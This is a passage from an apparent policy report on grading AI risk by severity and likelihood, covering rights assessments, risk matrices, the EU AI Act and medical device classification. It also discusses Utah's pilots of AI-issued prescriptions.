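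Malgieri and Santos propose grading the severity of the interference with a right instead of the damage or the violation. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them in the crowd is more severe, filming them in their living room is worse, and filming them in the toilet is near the top of the scale. A court will find a violation somewhere along this range, but interference varies in severity on both sides of that point.

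European courts already assess severity in rights cases. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must measure the seriousness of an interference and check that the public interest behind it is important enough to match. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it found that making telecoms companies retain everyone's traffic and location data was such a serious interference that, among crime-fighting aims, only fighting serious crime could justify it. The European Court of Human Rights considers both what is objectively at stake and how the applicant perceives the violation.

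For an assessment before use, Malgieri and Santos suggest three groups of questions, each answered with low, medium or high:

- How serious is the breach of the legal rules that protect the right? Assessors look at how long it lasts, how many people it could involve, whether anyone can undo it, and how the law itself treats it. For example, the GDPR's maximum fine for breaching its basic principles is twice the maximum for breaching many administrative duties.
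- How serious do people think it is? This covers society in general, the groups most affected, and individuals.
- What does it change in people's lives? This includes money, time, health, lost opportunities and social standing.

They leave out whether the organisation intended the interference, since intention matters for punishment but does not affect how severe the interference is.

Some of these measures are weaker than others. As Malgieri and Santos acknowledge, legislators also set fines with deterrence in mind, and a count of broken rules can mislead because one duty may appear in several articles of a law. Assessors also can't properly ask the affected individuals before a system exists, so they have to consult similar people. The method has no formula for turning the answers into a grade, and Malgieri and Santos do not test whether two teams would give the same system the same grade.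 It is still a better guide than a form with a box marked "severity", because it at least makes assessors explain their rating.

Some interferences with rights seem more serious than some physical injuries. Most people, for example, would rather have a bruise than be wrongly refused asylum. The two severity scales therefore can't simply be stacked, with every physical injury ranked above every interference with a right. The Court of Justice rejected a version of this ranking in the *Scalable Capital* cases (2024), holding that, for compensation under data protection law, physical injury is not by its nature more serious than non-material damage.

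### Likelihood changes with the unit

Suppose a benefits agency's system makes one wrong decision in every 10,000 and handles 200,000 decisions a year, so it makes about 20 wrong decisions a year. An error is unlikely if the agency measures likelihood per decision, but almost certain if it measures likelihood per year.

| Unit | Likelihood of at least one error |
| --- | --- |
| One decision | 0.01% |
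| One claimant who gets 12 decisions a year | About 0.12% |
| One working day with 800 decisions | About 7.7% |
| One year with 200,000 decisions | Practically 100%, with 20 errors expected |

The expected number of errors for the year is 200,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20. The likelihood of at least one is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the chance of a year without any is about one in 500 million. All four rows describe the same system, so a provider and a claimants' association could honestly describe an error as very rare and as certain, respectively.

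Gasiola and colleagues make a similar point about social media. Each post may have a tiny effect on a user's mental health, so the risk looks small when measured per post, but the effects accumulate over thousands of posts. They recommend estimating likelihood in more than one way, since no single definition suits every purpose. For a rights assessment, the most useful pair is probably the claimant's row, which shows the risk one person faces, and the yearly row, which shows how many people the agency will have to compensate.

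The calculation for the day and the year assumes that errors are independent, but software errors often are not. If the system fails on double-barrelled surnames, the 20 errors may all affect the same small group, possibly in the same week. The yearly total would be unchanged, but some claimants would have a far higher risk than 0.12% and most would have almost none.

Not every error causes harm. According to MedDeviceGuide, the probability of harm in ISO 14971 combines the chance that a hazardous situation arises with the chance that it hurts someone. If the agency's staff catch 15 of the 20 errors before payments stop, five people a year are harmed. The agency should use five as the yearly number of harms when it rates the residual risk, but it needs evidence that staff catch the other 15.

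### What a clean record proves

Organisations often support a low estimate of likelihood by citing a record with no incidents. The strength of this evidence depends on how many decisions the record covers.

If the true error rate is one in 10,000, a run of 10,000 decisions still has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Such a record therefore can't show that the rate is lower. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, an assessor can ask which rate would produce no errors only 5% of the time:

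(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Here p is the error rate and n is the number of decisions. After 200,000 decisions without an error, the upper limit on p is 3 in 200,000, or about one in 67,000. The agency can be fairly confident that its system's error rate is below one in 10,000. It can't conclude that the rate is zero, because at the upper limit it would still expect three errors in the next 200,000 decisions.

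This reasoning assumes that someone would have noticed every error. If staff notice only one in ten, the upper limit rises tenfold to 30 errors a year, and the clean record no longer rules out the original rate of one in 10,000. Violations of rights are easier to miss than a car crash or an overdose, because an applicant whom a system screens out usually cannot find out how it treated the others.

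The record must also come from the system now in use. A provider that replaces its model every month has direct evidence from about 16,700 decisions by the current version, which rules out only rates above roughly one in 5,600.

Gasiola and colleagues describe a dispute among statisticians about how to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. A frequentist, who estimates probability from how often something has occurred, may put it at zero. A Bayesian starts with a prior estimate and revises it as data come in, so the result stays above zero. The contrast is a little unfair to frequentists, who can also calculate upper limits like the one above. After 100 tests without a failure, the frequentist estimate is zero and the upper limit is 3%. But a provider allowed to report the zero would have a reason to test as little as possible, which is one form of the "risk hacking"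 that Gasiola and colleagues warn about.

Some harms have no useful record. Nobody can estimate from past cases how often a new model will help someone make a biological weapon. Medical device makers have a similar difficulty with new technology, and ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), the official guidance on applying ISO 14971, covers risks whose probability cannot be estimated. In such cases, an assessor has little choice but to rely mostly on severity.

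### Four ways to combine them

Gasiola and colleagues examine what the AI Act's "combination" of probability and severity could mean. The simplest reading is expected risk, in which an assessor multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Expected severity is the sum of P(E) × s(E) over all possible events, where P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. Because this is an average, it works well for harms that are frequent and similar, such as billing errors, but it can make a very unlikely catastrophe look minor.

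The second method is balancing. An assessor considers the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. The system then goes into the lowest tier that keeps the overall risk acceptable. Balancing can explain distinctions that expected risk cannot, such as the medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition at work. But it requires more information than the other methods, and some of that information is very hard to obtain. It also lets a benefit to one group outweigh a harm to another, which is a choice for legislators more than for a provider's compliance department.

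Under a severity-first rule, a regulator assesses severity first and considers likelihood only for systems that could do serious harm. A probability-first rule reverses the order. Severity is often easier to judge than likelihood, and starting with it means the regulator doesn't have to estimate probabilities for harmless systems.

Here are three invented systems, with one possible harm each. Severity is in points, and likelihood is per user per year. Under the expected-risk rule, a system is high-risk if its score is above 0.05. Under the severity-first rule, it is high-risk if the harm's severity is at least 50 points, unless the likelihood is below one in 100 million.

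| System and harm | Severity | Likelihood | Expected risk | Tier by expected risk | Tier by severity first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infusion pump software: fatal overdose | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | Lower | High |
| Benefits fraud check: payments wrongly stopped | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | High | High |
| Shop chatbot: wrong delivery day | 1 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 | High | Lower |

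Ranking by expected risk puts the chatbot in the high-risk tier and leaves out the pump, which almost nobody would want. Counting the pump's lesser harms barely helps. If the pump also gave one patient in 10,000 a mild overdose, scored at 10 points, its score would rise only from 0.001 to 0.002.

The expected-risk method depends heavily on how much worse a death is than a wasted afternoon, a ratio that nobody knows how to measure. A defender of the method could fairly argue that the points are wrong because a death is much more than 1,000 times as bad. At 100,000 points for a death, the pump would score 0.1 and join the high-risk tier. The severity-first rule requires only the judgement that a death and a stopped benefit are both above the line.

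Gasiola and colleagues stress that order matters because severity-first and probability-first rules pick out different systems, though this is true only if the rules differ in more than order. If a regulator has one cut-off for severity and one for likelihood, and a system must exceed both, the list is the same whichever the regulator checks first. In the example, severity does more than come first, because it puts a system in the tier and only a negligible likelihood can take it out. A probability-first rule that started with harms more likely than one in 10,000 and then applied the 50-point line would leave only the benefits system.

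### Does the AI Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act implicitly considers severity before likelihood. They point out that Article 5 prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, however likely the harm is. Where Article 5 does mention likelihood, as in the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, they treat it as a second step. They also argue that Annex III lists only uses with severe effects, and that Article 6(3) then exempts systems that are unlikely to cause them.

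The ban on biometric identification is weak evidence that legislators considered severity more important than likelihood. A system that scans every face in a square interferes with the privacy of everyone there each time it runs. The probability of that interference is close to 100%, so expected risk would also be high, and the ban is consistent with a rule based on either severity or expected risk. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities requires both severity and likelihood, so it doesn't show which one legislators considered more important either.

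Article 6(3) gives partial support. Its four exemptions mostly cover systems that play a small part in a decision, which can make harm less severe as well as less likely. The rule on profiling is better evidence, because a listed system that profiles people stays in the high-risk tier even if harm is unlikely.

The 2026 definition of a safety component is even stronger evidence, because its test of what a failure would endanger sets no threshold for how often the component fails. The provider of the surgical camera software can't avoid meeting the definition by showing that the image almost never freezes.

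On balance, severity-first is a good description of how the Act sorts systems into tiers, but it is an interpretation, not a rule that a court could apply. The Act's definition of risk gives severity and probability equal standing, and when the Commission adds a use to Annex III, it must show an equivalent or greater *risk*, not just an equally severe harm.

Human rights guidance is more explicit. The United Nations calls severity the "dominant factor" and advises that a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe impact lower priority. But that advice is about the order in which companies address problems, and they are supposed to address them all eventually, whereas a system in the lowest tier may never get a full assessment.

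A severity-first rule also depends partly on likelihood. Almost any system could conceivably contribute to a death. A calendar assistant, for example, might put a surgeon's shift on the wrong day. If assessors counted every conceivable harm, every system would be high-risk, so they have to limit themselves to reasonably foreseeable harms, which requires a judgement about probability. The rule can miss small, frequent harms too. Assessors who graded the social media feed one post at a time would rate it harmless, even though the harm from a year of use could be serious.

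### Risk matrices and the trouble with multiplying ranks

Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, usually in five steps each, with cells coloured from green to red. A matrix is easy to read and puts all of a system's risks on one page. It also makes disagreements easier to find, such as when a nurse thinks the engineers have put an overdose in the wrong row.

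The problems mostly begin when people number the steps on the severity and likelihood scales from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The numbers are only ranks, so a fatal injury (5) is worse than a minor one (2) but not necessarily two and a half times as bad.

Suppose system A has severity 5 and likelihood 2, and system B has severity 3 and likelihood 4. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 12, so B appears riskier. Now suppose the organisation numbers its five severity steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 because it thinks each is about twice as bad as the one before. The order of the steps is the same, but A now scores 16 × 2 = 32 and B scores 4 × 4 = 16, so A appears riskier even though neither system has changed. Gasiola and colleagues mention proposals for widening scales of this kind. These are probably more realistic than equal steps, but someone still has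 to justify the factor of two.

Multiplying also creates false ties. A very improbable death (5 × 1) gets the same score as a nuisance that happens all the time (1 × 5). The expected-risk calculation for the pump and the chatbot had the same result, but it used measured probabilities instead of arbitrary labels.

Wide steps lose information even if nobody multiplies the scores. If "unlikely" covers everything between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, a harm with a one in 1,100 chance shares a cell with one that is about 80 times rarer, while a harm with a one in 900 chance falls in the next column despite being only slightly more likely than the first.

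The simplest remedy is to stop multiplying severity by likelihood and assign a decision to each cell of the matrix. An organisation could require a full assessment for every cell in the "fatal" row except the most improbable, and for no cell in the "negligible" row. Managers can then read the decisions from the matrix and defend them. Where good data exist, actual probabilities are better, as in aviation regulators' numerical targets for serious failures.

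### Can anyone rank harms to rights?

The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave object to measuring risks to rights. They regard fundamental rights as moral boundaries that protect human dignity, so crossing one without justification is a serious wrong in itself. They accept that reading one private letter without permission is a less extensive violation than reading five years of someone's diaries, but they deny that this puts violations on a simple scale from trivial to serious. Statistical risk assessment began with harms that people can count, and they think its language encourages organisations to treat small violations as tolerable.

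Part of this objection is hard to answer. If severity has no unit, nobody can multiply it by a probability or add one person's loss of privacy to another's loss of a fair hearing. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission accepted, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on such effects. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to another country. But that sum settles a claim for compensation, and few people would take it as the value of the right.

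Gasiola and colleagues reply that assessors can rank harms without a common unit. A court ranks two interests whenever it decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. Enough such decisions would show roughly how judges compare different interferences. An assessor can also see that the diaries are worse than the letter without knowing how much worse.

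An ordering of harms by severity is enough for the severity-first rule, which only requires knowing which harms are above a line. Expected risk and the fuller version of balancing require severity to be measured as an amount. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that orderings rest on underlying amounts, and say that much of economics assumes this. Their argument doesn't need a claim this strong, and economists can explain a good deal of consumer choice from orderings alone.

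Different kinds of harm are harder to rank by severity. Two interferences with privacy are fairly easy to compare, but a wrongful visa refusal and a ban from an online forum are not, and few court decisions compare them directly. The United Nations notes that human rights law has no hierarchy of rights. An assessor can still compare particular harms by their gravity, reach and permanence, but won't be able to rank some pairs. This doesn't matter if both harms are clearly above the threshold for the high-risk tier. Near the threshold, the assessor will have to make a judgement and give reasons.

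Under Yeung and Bygrave's interpretation of a "risk to rights", an organisation must not go ahead with something that clearly violates a right, whatever its risk score. Where it is uncertain whether a new practice would violate a right, the safeguards should be stricter the higher the risk of a violation. Malgieri and Santos think this leaves too much open, because it gives organisations few criteria for telling how close they are to a clear violation. That criticism is fair, but the ban on clear violations is still valuable, because a scoring system without it could allow an employer to offset unlawful discrimination with an excellent score for data security.

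*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use scores. Assessors start with a broad use, such as AI in policing, and divide it into specific ones, such as face recognition or weighing evidence. For each, they ask which legal duties the system might breach and which rights it would promote or restrict. Where rights conflict, they argue for which should take priority, and that conclusion stands until a stronger argument or a new fact defeats it. This is close to how lawyers reason, and it leaves a record that an affected person could challenge. But the framework is still conceptual, with a formal model and algorithms left to future work. Two careful assessors could also reach opposite conclusions with equally good reasons, and the system's tier would then depend on who had the authority to decide.

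## How medical device rules scale the evidence required

Medical device regulators graded software by its possible harm years before lawmakers wrote general AI rules. They mostly choose a product's class by how severe the harm could be, and consider likelihood later, when the manufacturer has to show that the product is safe enough to sell. A higher class usually means more testing, documentation and outside review.

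### The regulators' grid

The usual starting point is a grid in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The grid covers software that has a medical purpose of its own, such as an app that examines photographs of moles, but not software that drives a machine, such as the code in an infusion pump.

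One side of the grid is the state of the patient:

- critical: accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health
- serious: accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or timely treatment matters for preventing irreversible damage, but a short delay is not normally dangerous
- non-serious: the condition changes slowly and predictably, and needs only minor treatment

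The other factor is the role of the software's output. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone acts on its output immediately or soon. It drives care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency. It informs care if it only sets out options or gathers information, without prompting immediate action.

| State of the patient | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
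| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. Each step down or to the right in the grid lowers the category by one, until it reaches I. A one-step reduction in the seriousness of the illness therefore has the same effect on the category as a one-step reduction in how decisive the role is.

IMDRF offered the categories as a common vocabulary, with no legal force. According to *SaMD classification*, a guide from the software vendor Greenlight Guru, few people use them on their own, but official EU guidance includes a table that matches them to EU classes.

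### Three products in the grid

IMDRF lists software that analyses brain scans to guide treatment of an acute stroke as an example of Category IV. The software has to distinguish a blocked blood vessel from a bleeding one, because a drug that dissolves clots can save a patient with a blockage but can kill a patient with a bleed.

The hospital tool that ranks emergency patients probably belongs in Category III. Some of these patients are critically ill, but sorting them by urgency counts as driving care because a doctor still makes the diagnosis.

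An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to adults in Utah. It treats people, which is the most decisive role, but mild acne is not a serious condition, so the system would be in Category II. The grid puts a system that can prescribe without a doctor below one that only sorts a queue. That is reasonable if severity matters most, since a badly chosen cream is much less dangerous than an untreated heart attack.

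A product's category depends heavily on how the manufacturer words its intended use. IMDRF puts software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant in Category IV, but puts software that photographs and monitors lesions to supplement a doctor's other information in Category III. The two products could use the same camera and model. If busy doctors accept whatever the second product suggests, it is in effect making the diagnosis. IMDRF limits how far wording can lower a category. Software for several conditions gets the highest category that any of them would give it, and a manufacturer that changes the intended use has to categorise the product again.

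Even IMDRF's own examples are hard to classify consistently. IMDRF puts an app that helps diabetic patients calculate their insulin doses in Category II, as an aid to treating a serious condition. But it also advises, in a note in the same framework, that a serious condition be considered critical if lay people use the software without professional support. A patient who calculates a dose alone at home seems to fit that description, which would put the app in Category III.

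The software's error rate does not affect its category. A stroke program that misreads one scan in 20 and one that misreads one in 2,000 are both in Category IV. Their manufacturers would have to meet the same evidence requirements, even though their results would be very different.

### What the 2025 document adds

In January 2025, IMDRF published *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81), which supplements the grid. It also covers software inside hardware devices, and it lists features that manufacturers and regulators should consider when they describe a product and its risks.

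| Feature | Range |
| --- | --- |
| User | From patients and carers to specialist physicians |
| Setting | From the home to an intensive care unit |
| Timing | From early screening to the final treatment decision |
| Autonomy | From advice that a user considers to output that takes effect without anyone's approval |
| Explainability | From logic that users can check to a "black box" |
| Change over time | From updates that the manufacturer controls to software that retrains itself |

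N81 distinguishes two intermediate degrees of autonomy. Supervised software acts without approval while someone watches and can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in some cases, such as a program that clears normal X-rays itself and sends abnormal ones to a radiologist. The X-ray program's most dangerous mistake is to call an abnormal image normal, because no radiologist then sees that image.

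These features distinguish products that the grid places in the same or nearby categories. If a dermatologist used Nolla's model in a clinic to suggest treatments for mild acne, that use would be in Category I or II, the same as the app's category or close to it. But errors are harder to catch in the app, because its user is a patient at home, its images come from a phone, and its output can be a prescription that no doctor has seen.

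N81 gives no weights for the features and no new categories, and IMDRF warns against using the list as a checklist. Two regulators could therefore describe a product identically and still put it in different classes. IMDRF accepts this because countries have different laws and attitudes to risk.

Two pieces of its advice are more definite. It recommends categorising software by its risk before safeguards, whereas Canada's questionnaire lets planned safeguards lower a system's level. It also recommends setting the probability of a software failure to 1 when estimating risk, because experts do not agree on how to calculate that probability. The assessor then estimates only what happens after the failure, such as whether a nurse notices it.

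N81 does not cover risks from associated hardware or data privacy breaches. It tells manufacturers to consider the whole device elsewhere, but a company that relied on N81 alone could describe a face-scanning app thoroughly without discussing who else might obtain the scans.

### EU classes and outside review

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes, and Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation sets out which class software belongs to. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a "notified body" must check the product and the manufacturer's quality system before sale.

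| Class | Software under Rule 11 | Review before sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Software that fits none of the descriptions below | The manufacturer normally checks its own product |
| IIa | Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes | A notified body audits the quality system and reviews the files of sample devices |
| IIb | Informs decisions that could cause a serious decline in health or an operation, or monitors vital signs where a change could mean immediate danger | Same as IIa, with samples from narrower groups of devices |
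| III | Informs decisions that could cause death or an irreversible decline in health | A notified body reviews the file of every device |

The law firm Gleiss Lutz points out that hardly any medical software is in class I, because nearly all of it informs some decision on diagnosis or treatment. An app that suggests a moisturiser for eczema can need outside review, just like one that helps a doctor plan treatment for a more serious illness.

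On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed to change this. An evaluation had found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices, according to the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). The measure was still a proposal in March 2026. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, said one aim was to bring Rule 11 closer to the IMDRF grid and keep software with little effect on patients out of the high classes.

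Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* describes class I as the new default, with higher classes for software that informs or drives care in serious or critical situations. Gleiss Lutz calls this a fundamental change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or above. Both views could be partly right, because the default would be new, but companies mostly build diagnostic AI for conditions such as cancer, stroke and heart disease, which are serious enough to keep it in a higher class.

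The products most likely to move are those for minor conditions. On Simmons & Simmons' description, an acne app could drop from class IIa to class I and no longer need a notified body. It could then also leave the AI Act's high-risk tier, since a medical device enters that tier through the product route only if it needs an outside conformity assessment. One change to device law would thus remove two sets of checks. (The proposal would also amend the AI Act's own list of product laws, according to the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*.)

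### US classes and routes to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. All devices must meet general controls, such as registration, labelling rules and quality requirements. Most class I devices need nothing more and can go on sale without FDA review. Class II devices must also meet special controls for their type, which may include performance tests. Class III is for devices that support life or could cause serious injury, and for new types that the FDA has not put in a lower class.

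A class III device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices take the easier "510(k)" route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no such product exists but the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can ask for a "De Novo" classification, which creates a new device type to which later products can claim equivalence.

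The amount of evidence required therefore depends on whether similar products have already been sold, as well as on the potential harm. The first company to sell software that finds a certain kind of fracture has to show that such software can be safe, while later companies have to show that theirs is about as good as an earlier product, often by running it on stored X-rays. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but a comparison with an earlier product is only as informative as the evidence for that product. Several products in a row could also pass despite each being slightly worse than the one before, so quality could decline over time.

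### Grading the engineering

Manufacturers also have to decide how carefully to build and document the code. Most follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software. Its safety classes, A to C, depend on the harm a software failure could contribute to.

| Class | Worst harm | Design | Testing | Documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | No injury, or no unacceptable risk once outside safeguards are in place | Requirements for the whole system | Tests of the whole system | Development plan, requirements, known faults, changes |
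| B | Injury that is not serious | Adds an architecture showing the parts and how they connect | Adds checks of each unit and of how the parts work together | Adds records of the architecture, of these tests and of how parts could contribute to hazards |
| C | Death or serious injury | Adds a detailed design for every unit and interface, and separation of critical parts where safety depends on it | Adds stricter acceptance criteria for units | Adds the detailed designs and evidence that the developers checked them |

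These safety classes are separate from the legal ones. A device in US class II can contain software in IEC class C, because the FDA's class reflects how well regulatory controls manage the risk of that kind of device, while the IEC class reflects the harm a software failure could cause. Safeguards outside the software can lower its IEC class. For example, software in an infusion pump with a mechanical flow limit could be in a lower class than software in a pump without one.

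IEC 62304 improves AI products less than it improves ordinary software. A reviewer can follow an ordinary program's detailed design line by line to see how it reaches its results, but a neural network's results depend mainly on numbers it learned from data. A company could document every unit of code to class C and still use a badly trained model. Evidence that the model recognises strokes has to come from testing it on patients' scans.

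### From hazard to residual risk

The risk management standard ISO 14971 ties this work together. A manufacturer of the emergency ranking tool would go through its cycle roughly as follows:

1. It describes the intended use and any foreseeable misuse. Nurses will use the tool to decide who sees a doctor first, and on a busy night some may follow it without looking at the patient.
2. It identifies hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone. For software, the hazard is usually wrong, late or missing information. Here, the tool might rank a heart attack near the bottom, so that a nurse leaves the patient in the waiting room.
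3. It estimates the severity and probability of the harm.
4. It compares the result with criteria that it set beforehand for acceptable risk.
5. It reduces risks that are too high, preferably through safer design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training.
6. It checks that the measures work, looks for new hazards that they create, and evaluates the residual risk. An alarm that sounds every few minutes, for example, may teach nurses to ignore it.
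7. Once the tool is in use, it collects complaints and incidents, and goes back to the earlier steps if they reveal something new.

Suppose nurses notice nine in ten wrong rankings of heart attack patients, and one in five of the patients they miss suffers serious harm. A wrong ranking then leads to serious harm in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases. If the hospital also records the heart rhythm of everyone who arrives with chest pain, and this catches three-quarters of the wrong rankings the nurses miss, the figure falls to 0.5%.

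Under N81's assumption that the software fails, the estimate would stay at 0.005. That makes sense for a programming fault, whose probability nobody can measure in advance, but manufacturers can test how often an AI model is wrong. If the tool misses 2% of heart attacks, the residual risk is 0.02 × 0.005, or one serious harm per 10,000 heart attack patients. It seems sensible to use 0.005 when choosing the class and the residual risk when judging the finished product, as long as the test patients resemble the hospital's own.

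Both numbers are based on the assumption that each safeguard works equally well for everyone the tool misses. But people with unusual symptoms are harder for both the tool and the nurse to assess. Women are more likely than men to have a heart attack without chest pain, and the extra heart test would not help patients who have no chest pain.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer that had to get new approval for every significant update would either update its model rarely or spend much of its time on applications. In 2022, the US Congress authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application.

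For AI, the FDA expects such a plan to have three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the new version, including what that version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose the stroke software's manufacturer wants to add new scanner models every few months. Its plan could require each new version to find at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed set of 2,000 scans, both overall and for each scanner type. The manufacturer could then release a version that finds 94% overall, but not if it finds only 88% on one scanner type. If the company wants the software to also detect brain tumours, it needs a new application, because the plan covered only strokes.

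This moves part of the assessment to the beginning and suits gradual, foreseeable improvements. But if developers try 30 versions and keep the one that scores best on the fixed test set, they may choose one that works better on those 2,000 scans than on new patients. Adding fresh scans for each release would help. Plans are also much harder to write for a product built on another company's general-purpose model, because the manufacturer may not know what will change in the next version.

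The EU could soon allow similar plans. The Commission's proposal would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on one where appropriate, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025).

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Device rules mostly require evidence before a product goes on sale. Utah is collecting some of that evidence from patients already using a product, and doctors do less checking as results come in. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on 5 October that the state had authorised Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe cases.

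ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
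| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the reviews a little differently, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage.

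The target of no serious adverse events is a weak test in the first stage, because seeing none in 100 patients rules out only rates above about 3%. Physicians also approve every prescription at that stage, so the result would reflect their decisions as well as the AI's. If 500 patients have no events, the rate is probably below 0.6%. That is more useful, but serious reactions to acne creams are rare enough that even a careless prescriber might cause none.

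The agreement target measures the AI more directly, but 100 cases is a small sample for that too. If physicians would disagree with 8% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, it would still have an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement in the first 100 cases. Agreement can also come too easily, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve a treatment they would not have chosen. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases. That is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on the number of cases and on what the clinicians saw before they answered.

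In the third stage, many mistakes would go unseen. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are seriously wrong, a 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of the five. The company also reviews every case with a side effect, which should catch treatments that irritate the skin but would miss an ineffective cream if the patient gave up on the app.

Utah tiers its pilots in practice, even without a grid, by requiring more of those whose patients could come to greater harm. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, an AI from the company Legion renews prescriptions and hands patients over to a clinician at signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. A physician must review the first 250 requests in advance and agree with more than 98%. For the next 1,000, which a physician reviews afterwards, the target is more than 99%. Legion can therefore have at most four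 disagreements in its first 250 cases, whereas Nolla can have five in its first 100.

The state's authorisation does not settle whether the app is legal under federal law. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, lasts 12 months and waives only certain state rules. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. ASCO AI in Oncology quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. If it needed review, the US device classes and routes to market apply regardless of Utah's agreement.

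In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending an earlier Utah pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The board complained that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Agreement rates can miss this harm, because a reviewer may find each renewal reasonable when the patient needs someone to ask whether the drug is still the right one. Nolla's pilot went through more medical review. Practising physicians and dermatologists examined its design before approval, and the company says it worked with the medical board.

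### Unequal performance as a safety matter

Device rules can treat unequal performance between groups as a safety problem. N81 counts a "reduction in effectiveness" as harm, as well as injury. One of its examples is unwanted bias in a decision-making system, even if the bias doesn't directly hurt a patient. It also tells manufacturers to consider how diverse the intended patients are and whether they include vulnerable groups. Its examples of relevant characteristics include age, sex, race, disability, skin tone and combinations of these.

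But N81 is voluntary and sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be. An overall target can hide such a gap, just as the emergency tool's overall miss rate does. Suppose 85 of Nolla's first 100 patients have light skin and 15 have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see in a photograph. If physicians disagree with one prescription in the first group and four in the second, overall agreement is exactly 95% and the system passes, even though agreement is 99% for patients with light skin and 73% for patients with dark skin. Separate targets for each group would reveal the gap, but they need more patients. Even if physicians disagreed with none of the prescriptions for 15 patients, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 18%.

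A safety assessor and a discrimination lawyer would also draw different conclusions from the same gap. The emergency tool misses 1% of heart attacks in men and 5% in women. The safety assessor compares each figure with the acceptable risk. If nurses without the tool miss 4% in men and 8% in women, the tool makes both groups safer, and the assessor may well approve it. The lawyer would ask why women's heart attacks are five times as likely to be missed as men's with the tool, when they were twice as likely without it, and whether the manufacturer could have narrowed the gap by training the model on more women's records.

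## How aviation scales assurance to the worst failure

Aviation regulators set a number for how unlikely a harm must be, while medical device regulators mostly leave that decision to manufacturers. An aircraft manufacturer grades each way a system could fail by how bad the result would be. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully engineers must develop the parts involved.

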